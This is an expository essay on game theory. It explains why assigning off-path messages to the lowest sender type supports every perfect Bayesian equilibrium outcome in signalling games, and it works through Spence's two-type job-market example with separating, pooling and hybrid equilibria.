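# Off-path beliefs in signalling games: why assuming the lowest type supports the most equilibria

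## Signalling games and the beliefs that Bayes' rule leaves open

A signalling game has two players, a sender who knows something and a receiver who would like to know it. The sender moves first, and the receiver sees the move, draws an inference from it and responds. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) brought such situations into economics with the case of an employer who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. Other examples, from *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024), are the owner of a private firm who keeps a large share of the stock to persuade investors that the firm is valuable, and a central bank that is tough on inflation today so that markets will expect it to be tough later.

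To describe an equilibrium of such a game, one has to specify what the receiver would conclude from every message, including those that nobody sends. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, determines these conclusions only for the messages that senders do send. Yet senders often avoid a message because of what the receiver would conclude from it. One way to specify the missing beliefs is to have the receiver assume the worst about anyone who sends an unexpected message. Depending on the game, this assumption may rule out equilibria that a more favourable one would support.

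### Types, messages, responses and beliefs

In *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel, 1990), chance first draws the sender's type t from a finite set. Both players know the prior π(t), the probability of each type, but only the sender learns which type was drawn. The sender then chooses a message m (Cho and Sobel write "signal"), and the receiver, who sees m but not t, chooses a response a. Each player's payoff may depend on the type, the message and the response, so sending a message can lower the sender's payoff, and lower it more for some types than for others.

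The sender's strategy gives the probability σ(m | t) that each type t sends each message m. It covers every type, although only one is real in any given play, because the receiver has to reason about what the others would have done. The receiver's strategy gives a response to every possible message, sent or not. The belief μ(t | m) is the probability the receiver assigns to type t after seeing m.

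The strategies together determine how often each combination of type, message and response occurs, and this distribution is the outcome. Two equilibria can have the same outcome but differ in how the receiver would respond to a message that nobody sends.

In many applications the types have a natural order, and senders get the response they like least when the receiver is certain of facing the lowest type. Stochastic dominance extends this order to beliefs. One belief dominates another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as much probability to the types above that threshold. Suppose a worker's productivity can be 1, 2 or 3. An employer who gives these values probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 puts 0.8 on "at least 2" and 0.5 on "at least 3". An employer with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 puts 0.6 and 0.3 on the same two events, so the first belief dominates the second. Expected productivity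 is 1 plus the two threshold probabilities, so it is 2.3 for the first employer and 1.9 for the second. In general, a dominating belief never has the lower expectation.

The order is only partial. An employer who is certain that productivity is exactly 2 assigns probability 1 to "at least 2" and 0 to "at least 3", and neither this belief nor the first employer's dominates the other. But every belief dominates certainty of the lowest type, which assigns probability 0 to any higher productivity.

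### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for the receiver after each message. Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, states it in three conditions:

1. Each type sends only messages that maximise its expected payoff, given how the receiver responds to each message.
2. After every message, sent or unsent, the receiver's response maximises their expected payoff given their belief.
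3. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If at least one type sends m with positive probability, then

μ(t | m) = σ(m | t) π(t) / Σₛ σ(m | s) π(s),

where the sum runs over all types s.

The second condition separates this from a plain Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In a Nash equilibrium the receiver may plan an absurd response to an unsent message, since the plan doesn't affect the receiver's payoff as long as nobody sends that message. An employer could threaten to pay nothing to anyone with an unusual level of education, even though every applicant is worth something. Game theorists usually rule out empty threats with subgame perfection, which requires sensible play in every part of the game that can stand as a game by itself, but it doesn't rule them out here. Manea explains in *Game Theory* that when payoffs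 depend on an initial move by chance that some player has not seen, the only such part is the whole game, and we can't analyse what follows a message on its own until we specify what the receiver believes.

Battigalli points out that each condition links two of the three unknowns. The first links the two strategies, the second links the receiver's strategy to the beliefs, and the third links the beliefs to the sender's strategy. So one can't work out the unknowns one after another. Spence guessed the employer's beliefs and then checked whether the resulting behaviour would confirm them, and people still solve small signalling games this way. Battigalli's more systematic procedure starts from each plan the receiver could sensibly have, finds the sender's best reply to it, and then looks for a belief that justifies the plan and agrees with Bayes' rule.

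In a separating equilibrium every type sends a different message, so the receiver learns the sender's type from any message sent in equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium all types send the same message, which carries no information, so the receiver's belief after it is the prior. In intermediate equilibria, some types share a message or a type randomises between messages. An off-path message is one that no type sends with positive probability in a given equilibrium, and the receiver's belief after it is an off-path belief. When messages can vary finely, as years and months of education can, nearly all of them are off path, and in a pooling equilibrium all but one are.

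### A job market with two types

Spence's numerical example is simple enough to illustrate most of the argument. A worker has productivity 1 with probability p and productivity 2 with probability 1 − p, and only the worker knows which. The worker chooses an amount of education m ≥ 0. Its cost is m divided by productivity, so it costs the low type m and the high type m/2. Education adds nothing to productivity in this example, so its only possible use is to persuade the employer, and it can do that only because it costs the high type less. Spence called this negative relation between cost and productivity the critical assumption, and he counted time and psychic strain as costs.

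The employer pays a wage equal to the productivity they expect. If q(m) is the probability that the employer gives to the high type after seeing education m, the wage is

1 · (1 − q(m)) + 2 · q(m) = 1 + q(m).

Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, uses the same example and gives two ways to justify the wage rule. Two firms could compete for the worker and bid the wage up until neither makes a profit, or a single firm could have a loss equal to the square of the gap between the wage and the worker's true productivity, so that its best offer is again the expected productivity. Either way, condition 2 already rules out any wage below 1 or above 2.

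A worker's payoff is the wage minus the cost of education:

- low type: 1 + q(m) − m
- high type: 1 + q(m) − m/2

With only two types, a belief is a single number q, and one belief dominates another exactly when its q is at least as large. The low type is the lowest type in the sense defined above, since both workers like a wage of 1 least.

### Wages that nobody receives

In one separating equilibrium, the low type gets no education and the high type chooses m = 1.5. Bayes' rule fixes the beliefs at these two levels as q(0) = 0 and q(1.5) = 1, so the wages are 1 and 2. Neither type gains by imitating the other. The low type gets 1, and would get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by choosing m = 1.5. The high type gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and would get 1 with no education.

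But a worker could choose other levels of education. A level of 1.2 would be enough to deter the low type even at the top wage, since 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 is still less than 1. If the employer would pay 2 for an education of 1.2, the high type would choose that level instead of 1.5 and get 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, so 1.5 would not be an equilibrium choice. The high type therefore stays at 1.5 only if the wage offered at 1.2 is low enough, even though nobody receives that wage in equilibrium.

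The wage at each unused level m must be low enough that neither type gains by switching to it. The high type keeps its current level as long as the wage at m minus m/2 is at most 1.25, and the low type stays at zero as long as the wage at m minus m is at most 1.

| Unused education level | Highest wage that does not tempt the low type | Highest wage that does not tempt the high type | Highest q(m) compatible with the equilibrium |
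|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 2.20 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.8 | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.00 |

At education levels below 0.5, the low type would be the first to deviate, because a little education costs both types little and any appreciable rise in the wage would cover it. Above 0.5, the high type would be the first to deviate. Beyond 1.5, no belief can upset the equilibrium, since even a wage of 2 would not cover the extra cost of education.

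Many different beliefs fit under these ceilings. Spence's employer believes that anyone below the threshold of 1.5 has productivity 1 and anyone at or above it has productivity 2. Zeng's employer, in the equilibria worked out for this example, believes that every off-path message comes from the low type. If the high type chooses 1.5, the two employers would pay different wages for an education of 1.8, but the outcome is the same because nobody chooses that level.

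Experience would not teach the employer which of these beliefs is right either. Spence thought of the market as a loop in which employers hire based on their beliefs, later see how productive the new workers are, and revise their beliefs. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that survives this process. Beliefs about education levels that some workers choose must be accurate to survive, while beliefs about other levels are never tested. Spence made this point about an equilibrium in which nobody gets any education while the employer holds firm views about people who do. Experience confirms those views "in a somewhat degenerate, but perfectly acceptable, sense", since there are no data about such people that could contradict them. Spence thought the point applied well beyond this example. If an employer's beliefs drive a whole group of workers into another labour market, the employer never gets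 the experience that might have changed those beliefs.

### Zero divided by zero

Put the unused level m = 1.2 into Bayes' rule and the difficulty is plain. Neither type chooses it, so σ(1.2 | low) and σ(1.2 | high) are both zero, and

q(1.2) = 0 · (1 − p) / [0 · (1 − p) + 0 · p] = 0/0.

Statisticians seldom face this problem. Battigalli compares the sender's types to urns of different composition and the message to a ball drawn from one of them. In ordinary statistics, one lists the possible urns in advance and can make sure that every colour has some chance of being drawn. In a game, the players' own decisions determine the probabilities, and there can be an equilibrium in which nobody chooses 1.2. Assuming that every message has a positive probability would exclude equilibria that the theory is meant to study.

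Condition 3 therefore applies only where the denominator is positive, and the definition allows any q(1.2) between 0 and 1. Wolitzky's wording makes this freedom explicit by requiring only that the receiver's response to an off-path message be a best response to *some* belief. Signalling games often have many equilibria for this reason, and much later work develops refinements, which are further tests that rule out some of them.

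### Why trembles do not settle the matter

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed a stricter solution concept that seems at first to close the gap. It requires every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game, so beliefs must be specified both on and off the path of play. These beliefs must also be consistent. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, explain that beliefs on the path come from the strategies by Bayes' rule, while beliefs off the path are limits of beliefs computed from totally mixed strategies, in which players choose every available action with positive probability. The small probabilities can be thought of as mistakes, or trembles. They ensure that every message is sometimes sent, so Bayes' rule always gives a belief, and the limit is taken as the trembles shrink to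 zero.

It goes wherever one likes. (The definition is for finite games, so let education come in small steps up to some maximum rather than in a continuum.) Suppose the low type chooses 1.2 by mistake with probability ε, and the high type with probability ε². Then

q(1.2) = (1 − p) ε² / [(1 − p) ε² + p ε] = (1 − p) ε / [(1 − p) ε + p],

and this tends to 0 as ε shrinks. With p = 1/2 it is about 0.09 when ε is 0.1, and about 0.01 when ε is 0.01. In the limit the employer is certain that a worker with an education of 1.2 is the low type. Both types make mistakes, but the high type's mistakes become so much rarer that a mistake is as good as proof of low productivity. Swap the two error rates and the belief tends to 1 instead.

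Anything in between is just as easy. Let the low type err with probability ε and the high type with probability kε. Now ε cancels, and

q(1.2) = (1 − p) k / [(1 − p) k + p].

If k = 1, both types err equally often and the off-path belief equals the prior, q = 1 − p. With p = 1/2, q reaches the table's ceiling of 0.85 when the high type errs about 5.7 times as often as the low type. The same method works with any finite number of types. To obtain a target belief μ(t | m), let each type t with μ(t | m) > 0 err with probability ε μ(t | m)/π(t), and let the remaining types err with probability ε². Multiplying by the prior gives ε μ(t | m) for the first group, and the ε² terms for the rest become negligible by comparison as ε goes to zero, so the belief converges to the target.

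In a signalling game, consistency adds nothing to Bayes' rule. Cho and Sobel say that it "imposes no restrictions" on beliefs after a message that no type sends. Zeng notes, following a 1991 result of Fudenberg and Tirole, that every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a signalling game is also a sequential equilibrium. Trembles can produce any belief after an unsent message because the sender moves once, each message has its own error rates, and the receiver forms one belief per message.

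Consistency can restrict beliefs when a single set of trembles has to account for several of them at once. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) studies trade in which one side names a price and the other side, who may have private evidence of their own about the item's value, accepts or refuses. The responder must attribute an unexpected price to the same error rates whatever their evidence. This restriction disappears when the responder has no private evidence.

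Trembles also give no reason to prefer one off-path belief to another, since nothing in the definition explains why a highly productive worker should be so much more careful than a less productive one. Durvasula and Roughgarden use trembles in this permissive way. In their first example, an item has quality 1 or 2 with equal probability, the seller knows which, and the buyer reads every price that sellers do not use in equilibrium as a sign of low quality. They justify this reading by letting the errors of sellers with high-quality items become negligible relative to those of sellers with low-quality items. The opposite pattern of errors would be equally consistent, and the buyer would then take an unused price of about 3/2 as proof of high quality. A seller with a low-quality item worth 1 to them gets about 1.02 in this equilibrium but could then get about 1.13 by naming that price, so the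 equilibrium would not survive this belief.

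## Why belief in the lowest type supports every equilibrium outcome

In the separating equilibrium where the high type gets an education of 1.5, the employer can put a probability of at most 0.85 on the high type after seeing an education of 1.2. If the probability were higher, a worker would gain by deviating to 1.2. Believing that the worker is the low type prevents deviations to this and every other unused level. More generally, under conditions that many applications meet, if any off-path beliefs support an outcome, the lowest-type belief supports it as well.

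Cho and Sobel say that beliefs support an *equilibrium* when the beliefs and the two strategies together satisfy the definition. But a receiver who changes their beliefs about an unsent message will usually change their planned response to it, so the strategies will no longer be the same. The outcome can still be the same, since nobody sends the message. We therefore say that off-path beliefs support an *outcome* if some perfect Bayesian equilibrium has those beliefs and that outcome.

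The lowest-type belief supports the "most" equilibria in the sense that it supports every outcome supported by any other rule that assigns a belief to each message for use when that message is off path. This is stronger than supporting a larger set of outcomes, because a larger set could still lack an outcome that some other belief supports. Size is also a poor measure when education is continuous, since the sets are often infinite. Because every perfect Bayesian equilibrium has some off-path beliefs, the outcomes supported by the lowest-type belief are the complete set of perfect Bayesian equilibrium outcomes.

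The claim would be false if we counted each combination of strategies and beliefs as a separate equilibrium, because only one combination with a given outcome has the receiver respond to every unsent message by believing that the sender is the lowest type.

### The premises

The result needs four premises:

1. Every type prefers higher responses.
2. The receiver's best response rises when beliefs rise in the sense of stochastic dominance.
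3. Every type can send every message.
4. There is a lowest type.

Cho and Sobel state the preference for higher responses as their assumption A1′. If a > b, then u(t, m, a) > u(t, m, b) for every type t and message m, where u is the sender's payoff. Every type must prefer a higher wage, but types may value a raise differently, and a message may reduce one type's payoff far more than another's. The assumption only compares responses to the same message, so it doesn't determine whether a worker prefers a high wage after long schooling to a low wage after none.

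On the receiver's side, the argument uses two assumptions about the payoff v(t, m, a). Under A2, v is continuous in the message and the response, and for a known type it has a single peak in the response ("strictly quasiconcave" in Cho and Sobel's terms). Under A3, the marginal value of a higher response, ∂v/∂a, increases with the type. In the job market, an employer whose loss is the squared gap between wage and productivity has v = −(a − t)², so ∂v/∂a = 2(t − a). Raising the wage from 1.4 to 1.5 brings it closer to the high type's productivity and further from the low type's. Cho and Sobel conclude that the best response is a continuous function of the belief and increases with stochastic dominance. But an average of several single-peaked payoffs can have two peaks, so guaranteeing a unique best response to every belief requires a slightly stronger assumption, such as concavity in the response,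 which the job-market payoff satisfies. The theorem doesn't depend on this, as the proof will show.

If some types could not send a message, the receiver might be unable to attribute it to the lowest type. A certificate that only able workers can obtain is one example. In Cho and Sobel's model, every type can choose from the same set of messages.

A finite ordered list of types always has a lowest type, but other sets of types may not. For example, if productivity can be any number above 1 but not 1 itself, every type has another below it, so the employer has no most pessimistic belief.

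The argument does not need Spence's critical assumption that education costs less for more productive workers. It works however costs vary with type, even if messages cost nothing or senders enjoy sending them. Cho and Sobel do need a general form of the assumption to single out one outcome.

### The proof

The types are labelled 1 to n, and a₁(m) is the receiver's best response to message m when it is certain the sender is type 1. No belief justifies a response below a₁(m). This follows from the second premise, since every belief dominates certainty of the lowest type, and also directly from A3.

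Take any response c below a₁(m). If the type is t, moving up from c to a₁(m) changes the receiver's payoff by v(t, m, a₁(m)) − v(t, m, c). That change is the sum of the marginal gains along the way, and A3 makes each marginal gain larger for higher types, so the total is smallest for type 1. Even for type 1 it is positive, because a₁(m) is the single best response to that type. Averaging over any belief μ therefore gives

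Σₜ μ(t) [v(t, m, a₁(m)) − v(t, m, c)] ≥ v(1, m, a₁(m)) − v(1, m, c) > 0.

The receiver would do better with a₁(m) than with c whatever they believe. In the job market, where productivities are 1 and 2, this means that no belief gives an expected productivity below 1.

Now take any perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Let u*(t) be type t's payoff in it, and let a(m) be the receiver's response to an unsent message m. Keep the sender's strategy, and keep the receiver's beliefs and responses after every message that some type sends. After every unsent message, replace the belief with the lowest-type belief and the response with a₁(m). The result is again an equilibrium:

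1. No type gained by deviating to m in the original equilibrium, so u(t, m, a(m)) ≤ u*(t) for every t.
2. The old response was optimal for some belief, so a₁(m) ≤ a(m).
3. Every type prefers higher responses, so u(t, m, a₁(m)) ≤ u(t, m, a(m)) for every t.
4. Together these give u(t, m, a₁(m)) ≤ u*(t), so no type gains by sending m after the replacement either.
5. Responses to the other messages have not changed. Each type's equilibrium payoff is therefore still u*(t), and no type has acquired a reason to switch to a message that another type sends.
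6. The receiver's new response to m is optimal for the new belief, and Bayes' rule doesn't restrict that belief. Beliefs and responses on the path were already correct.

Each type sends the same messages and receives the same responses to them as before, so the outcome is unchanged. The argument also holds if a(m) is a random choice among several best responses to m. Each of these responses is at least a₁(m), so every type likes the mixture at least as much as a₁(m), whatever its attitude to risk.

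The comparison in line 3 has to hold for all types at once, because the receiver doesn't know who is deviating and can plan only one response to each message. If a low wage deterred one type of worker but attracted another, lowering the wage to deter the first could bring in the second. This can't happen when all types rank the responses in the same order, because the response that is worst for one type is then worst for every type.

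Other beliefs can be ranked in the same way. If one rule for off-path beliefs dominates another at every message, the less optimistic rule leads to responses that are no higher, so it supports every outcome that the more optimistic one supports. This comparison uses the full second premise, because neither rule has to be the lowest-type belief. In the job market, the wage depends only on expected productivity, so a belief with lower expected productivity deters deviations at least as well, even when neither belief dominates the other.

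### Earlier statements

Economists have long known how to construct equilibria from lowest-type beliefs. In *Signalling*, a survey chapter for a handbook of game theory, Kreps and Sobel (1994) assume that types and responses are ordered, that senders prefer higher responses, and that responses rise with stochastic increases in the receiver's assessment. They observe that many equilibrium outcomes then exist in which the receiver "threatens with beliefs", putting probability one on the worst type after any unexpected message and responding accordingly. They offer this as an explanation of why there are so many outcomes, but don't claim that the threat supports every outcome that any other belief supports. Wolitzky also teaches it as a construction, using lowest-type beliefs to sustain a continuum of separating equilibria and another of pooling equilibria in the job market.

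Lou (2023) proves a result of the stronger kind as a lemma in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*. In the model, the sender runs private experiments and chooses how much of the resulting evidence to disclose. Lou shows that requiring off-path beliefs to give the sender the lowest payoff compatible with the disclosed evidence leaves the set of equilibrium outcomes unchanged. The proof uses the same replacement of off-path beliefs with harsher ones. A sender who preferred not to send an off-path message under the original belief still prefers not to send it under the harsher one.

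Lou's premises are different, though. In one example, a professor who wants a raise shows a dean the results of experiments on whether her research is good. If a result could only have come from good research, the dean can't respond by believing that the research is bad, so the harshest belief depends on what the message proves. Lou also assumes that the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, not on whether the research is good, so the same belief is harshest for every sender who can send a given message. In the job market, workers of different types have different costs, but the same belief is harshest for all of them because they all prefer higher wages.

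Changing off-path responses while holding everything else fixed is common in the field. A proof in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) changes the receiver's off-path responses to turn one kind of equilibrium into another with the same path. Like line 5, it uses the fact that senders have no new reason to switch between on-path messages if the responses to those messages don't change.

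### The payoff that every type can secure

To check an outcome from the definition alone, one has to find a belief for every unsent message. The theorem makes the search unnecessary, because it is enough to try the lowest-type belief. Let

L(t) = maxₘ u(t, m, a₁(m)).

This is the best payoff that type t can get when the receiver takes it for the lowest type no matter what it sends. (If no message attains the maximum, the least upper bound does the same work.) An outcome is supportable exactly when three conditions hold:

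- After every on-path message, the receiver's response is optimal given the belief from Bayes' rule.
- No type gains by sending a message that another type sends, and a type that uses several messages gets the same payoff from each.
- Every type t gets at least L(t).

Any equilibrium meets the first two conditions by definition. It also meets the last one, because type t can send any message m, and the response to m, on or off the path, is never below a₁(m). Type t can therefore get at least u(t, m, a₁(m)) from the m it likes best. Conversely, suppose an outcome meets all three conditions and the receiver holds the lowest-type belief after every unsent message. Type t can then get at most L(t) by sending an unsent message, so it does not gain by deviating.

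In the job market, a worker whom the employer takes for the low type earns a wage of 1 at any education level, so the worker does best with no education. L is therefore 1 for both types. In the equilibrium with an education of 1.5, the low type gets 1 and the high type gets 1.25, so both get at least L. These two comparisons replace checking the wage ceilings at 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and every other unused education level.

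The minimum payoff that an equilibrium must give can differ between types, and it can rule out some outcomes. Suppose workers enjoy some education for its own sake, and a worker with productivity t and education m gets the wage plus m − m²/(2t). At a wage of 1, the low type (t = 1) does best with m = 1 and gets 1.5, while the high type (t = 2) does best with m = 2 and gets 2. If the two types are equally likely, the pooled wage is 1.5. Both types would then get 1.5 if they chose no education, but the high type would switch to m = 2 even if the employer then took it for the low type, so no off-path belief can support this outcome. Pooling at m = 1 is possible because it gives the low type 2 and the high type 2.25.

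Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025), in *A belief-based approach to signaling*, give the corresponding condition without assuming any order on types or responses. For every message, some belief must have an optimal response that leaves no type better off than in equilibrium. The payoffs of all types must be checked together, since a response that deters one type from sending the message may make it profitable for another. Under the premises above, the condition separates into one inequality for each type. Koessler and colleagues obtain a similar simplification when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on type. The equilibrium payoff must then be at least what the sender gets from the best message when the receiver answers each message with the response that is worst for the sender among those some belief justifies.

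Kreps and Sobel also distinguish this threat from the empty threats that a Nash equilibrium permits, which they describe as threats to "blow up the world". If the employer could threaten to pay nothing to workers without education, a low type might get an education of 0.5 for a wage of 1, leaving a payoff of 0.5. Lowest-type beliefs can't sustain this outcome, because even an employer who is certain of facing the low type pays an uneducated worker 1.

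When messages do not directly affect either player's payoff, the receiver does not need to punish unexpected ones. Koessler and colleagues point out that the receiver can treat an unexpected message like one that senders already use. The payoff bar is then redundant, because each type already gets a response at least as high as the one for the lowest type and cannot save on costs by switching messages.

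### What separation gives the lowest type

In a separating equilibrium, type 1 gets exactly L(1). It can't get less, because no type can get less than its bar. It also can't get more. When it sends its message m₁, the receiver learns that it is type 1 and responds with a₁(m₁), so type 1's payoff is u(1, m₁, a₁(m₁)). This is one of the payoffs whose maximum is L(1), so it can't exceed L(1). The lowest type must therefore send whatever message it would choose if its type were public.

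For the job market, Wolitzky puts this in terms of wages. The lowest type earns its own productivity in any separating equilibrium, and no belief would lead the market to pay it less, so it has no reason to get any education. Kreps and Sobel make the argument for a seller who proposes both a warranty and a price for a used car. Suppose the worst car is best sold without a warranty, and a buyer who knew its quality would value it at 3,000 dollars. The seller can ask for 2,999 dollars and be sure of a sale, because no belief about the car would make the buyer value it at less than 3,000. The same is true of any discount, however small, so the seller must get at least 3,000 in equilibrium. If the offer reveals the car's quality, the buyer won't pay more than 3,000.

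The argument requires only that the lowest type sometimes sends a message that no other type sends. It therefore covers intermediate equilibria in which the lowest type randomises between revealing itself and joining other types. It doesn't cover pooling, where the lowest type benefits from sharing a message with higher types and often gets more than L(1). It also doesn't determine the payoffs of higher types under separation. A higher type may earn well above its bar, and how far above depends on the cost of the message it sends to separate itself.

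### Temptations that no off-path belief can remove

The lowest-type belief applies only to messages that nobody sends. Suppose that in a separating outcome the low type gets no education and the high type chooses 0.8. The high type would get 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, above its bar of 1, and the low type would get 1, which meets its bar exactly. But a low type who also chose 0.8 would earn a wage of 2 and get 1.2 after subtracting the cost of the education. The outcome is therefore not an equilibrium, however pessimistic the beliefs about unsent messages are.

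In the proposed outcome, only high types choose an education of 0.8, so Bayes' rule requires the employer to believe that any worker with that education is a high type. A low type who copies them looks the same, so the employer can't deter copying by being suspicious. Bayes' rule leaves the belief about 0.8 unrestricted only in equilibria where nobody chooses 0.8, and there a pessimistic belief can keep the wage for that education low.

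The receiver can make every off-path message unattractive by responding as if the lowest type had sent it, so the proof doesn't rely on message costs to deter deviations. In a separating equilibrium, however, the costs of the on-path messages have to keep low types from copying high ones.

### Permissive, plausible, or the only belief that works

The theorem shows that the lowest-type belief is the most permissive. It does not imply that receivers ought to hold that belief or that an equilibrium requires it.

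Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling* has an example in which other beliefs support the same outcome as the lowest-type belief. A worker's productivity is 2 or 5.5 with equal probability, and the only choice is whether to get one unit of education, which costs 8 divided by productivity. In the pooling equilibrium nobody gets educated, and the wage is 3.75. Rasmusen's employer keeps the prior after seeing an educated worker and would pay them 3.75 too, so workers gain nothing from education. An employer with the lowest-type belief would pay educated workers 2, which also supports this outcome. But an employer certain that educated workers are the productive ones would pay them 5.5. A productive worker would then get educated, since 5.5 − 1.45 = 4.05 is more than 3.75, and the pooling equilibrium would fail. It survives as long as the employer is no more than about 92 per cent sure that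 an educated worker has high productivity.

Fewer beliefs support an equilibrium when a type gets only the least it would accept. In the separating equilibrium with an education of 1.5, the low type chooses no education and gets 1, which is that minimum. The employer can therefore assign the high type a probability of at most 0.01 after seeing an education of 0.01. Otherwise the low type would choose that education, because the increase in its wage would exceed the cost. The equilibrium nearly requires the lowest-type belief at the smallest amounts of education, but it allows a much wider range of beliefs at higher levels.

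The proof does not depend on which type would want to send an unexpected message, so the lowest-type belief can be implausible. In the same equilibrium, only the high type could gain by deviating to an education of 1.2, so someone who saw a worker with 1.2 might reasonably suspect the high type. Under the lowest-type belief, they are instead certain that the worker is the low type, who could only lose by this choice. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief. Kreps and Sobel turn to this problem immediately after describing the threat. They write that much of the work on refinements starts from the idea that certain unexpected messages are unlikely to have come from low types, and that the receiver should therefore respond to them more favourably.

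Testing an outcome against the lowest-type belief is more informative when the outcome fails than when it survives. If it fails, no other off-path belief can support it, so one calculation is enough to rule it out. If it survives, then at least one belief supports it, but that belief may be one that no sensible receiver would hold.

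## How many equilibria each off-path belief supports in the job-market example

In the two-type job market, as before, an education of m costs the low type m and the high type m/2, and the wage is 1 + q(m). Let s be the high type's education. The lowest-type belief supports an equilibrium for every s from 0 to 2. If the employer keeps the prior after seeing an unexpected education, there is only one equilibrium, and if the employer assumes that any worker with an unexpected education is the high type, there is none.

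### The lowest-type belief

Under the lowest-type belief, an equilibrium has to give each type at least 1, and neither type may gain by copying the other.

In a separating equilibrium, the low type gets no education and receives a payoff of 1, while the high type chooses education level s and earns a wage of 2.

- The low type does not copy the high type if 2 − s ≤ 1, which means s ≥ 1.
- The high type gets at least 1 if 2 − s/2 ≥ 1, which means s ≤ 2.

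Every s from 1 to 2 satisfies both conditions, whatever the proportion of low types. Spence found the same range but without its endpoints, where one type is indifferent between the two education levels. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) point out that we would now call Spence's "informational equilibrium" a sequential equilibrium. Economists call the outcome with s = 1 the Riley outcome, or the least-cost separating outcome, because no lower level of education would keep the low type from copying the high type.

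In a pooling equilibrium both types choose s and earn the average productivity, p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The low type gets at least 1 if 2 − p − s ≥ 1, so s can be at most 1 − p. The high type would accept twice as much education, so only the low type's condition limits s. When the proportion of low types, p, is smaller, the wage is higher and makes up for more education. Workers can pool at any level up to 0.5 when p = 0.5, and up to 0.8 when p = 0.2.

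When both types pool at a positive level, employers require an education that doesn't help them tell the types apart. Workers still get it, because anyone without it would earn only 1. Spence noticed that this can happen even when education is no cheaper for productive workers. If an education of m cost both types m, they could still pool at any level up to 1 − p, although education could then never convey information.

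The range between 1 − p and 1 is too costly for pooling and too cheap for separation. It contains equilibria in which the high type chooses s and the low type randomises between 0 and s. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, calls such mixtures hybrid equilibria and notes that discussions of Spence's game often ignore them. The low type randomises only if both levels give it the same payoff. With no education it reveals itself and gets 1, so

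1 + q(s) − s = 1, and therefore q(s) = s.

The employer's belief has to equal the level of education. If the low type chooses s with probability λ, Bayes' rule gives

q(s) = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + pλ],

which falls from 1 to 1 − p as λ rises from 0 to 1. So s must lie between 1 − p and 1, and solving for λ gives

λ = (1 − p)(1 − s) / (ps).

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.75, a third of the low types get educated. Three quarters of the educated workers are then high types, so educated workers earn a wage of 1.75. A low type gets 1 whether educated (1.75 − 0.75) or not, and a high type gets 1.375.

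Wagner finds a hybrid equilibrium for every education level s between 0 and 1, but in a smaller game where the employer can only ignore education or treat it as proof of productivity, and randomises between the two. When the wage equals expected productivity, levels below 1 − p don't support a hybrid equilibrium. Even if every low type chose such a level, the extra wage would exceed the cost of the education, so no low type would be willing to go without it.

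The three families meet at s = 1 − p and s = 1. In the pooling range, the high type's payoff falls as s rises because the wage stays the same. In the partly separating range, the payoff rises with s because fewer low types choose the higher education level, so each additional unit raises the wage by 1 and costs the high type only 1/2. From s = 1 on, the payoff falls again because the wage stays at 2.

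The high type can randomise too. Again let p = 0.5, and suppose all low types and a third of the high types get no education, while the other high types choose 1.5. A quarter of the uneducated workers are then high types, so the wage without education is 1.25. A high type gets 1.25 without education and 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 with it, and a low type would be worse off choosing 1.5. The lowest-type belief supports this outcome as well.

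But no equilibrium uses more than three levels of education. The two types can't both be indifferent between the same two levels, because the wage difference would have to equal the whole difference in education for the low type and half of it for the high type. So they share at most one level. The wage is 1 at any level that only low types choose and 2 at any level that only high types choose, so each type uses at most one level of its own, because no one would choose more education for the same wage.

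The same pattern holds in Rasmusen's example, with productivities of 2 and 5.5, if workers can choose any amount of education. The lowest-type belief then supports pooling at education levels up to 7/16, separation at levels from 7/8 to 77/32, and, by the same calculation as above, partly separating equilibria at levels between 7/16 and 7/8.

### The prior belief

If the employer keeps the prior after an unexpected message, it pays 2 − p for every unused level of education. In a separating equilibrium the low type gets 1, but with p = 0.5 it could choose an education of 0.01 and get 1.5 − 0.01 = 1.49. For any p below 1, the low type gains by deviating to a small enough amount of education, so no separating equilibrium survives. The partly separating equilibria in which the low type randomises fail for the same reason.

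One argument covers all the remaining cases. Since at most three levels are in use, there are unused levels as close to zero as one likes, and each type can get as close to 2 − p as it likes by choosing one of them. An equilibrium must therefore give both types at least 2 − p. But the average wage is exactly 2 − p in every equilibrium, because the beliefs that Bayes' rule produces average out to the prior:

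Σₘ Pr(m) · [1 + q(m)] = 1 + (1 − p) = 2 − p.

The average payoff is this wage minus the average cost of education. If neither type gets less than 2 − p, the average cost must be zero, so nobody gets any education. Pooling at zero is an equilibrium under the prior belief, since education would cost something and leave the wage unchanged.

The prior is a plausible off-path belief. Rasmusen derives it from the rules of the game by giving a worker a 0.001 chance of free education, regardless of ability. If nobody else gets educated, an employer who meets an educated worker knows the education was free, and Bayes' rule gives the prior.

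Separation collapses only when workers can choose small amounts of education. In Rasmusen's version they can choose only 0 or 1, so separation survives because there is no unused level to deviate to. More generally, if education comes in steps of size d, a low type who makes the smallest deviation from a separating equilibrium gets 2 − p − d, which is no more than 1 if d is at least 1 − p. With p = 0.5 and steps of half a unit, the prior belief again supports separation at s = 1.

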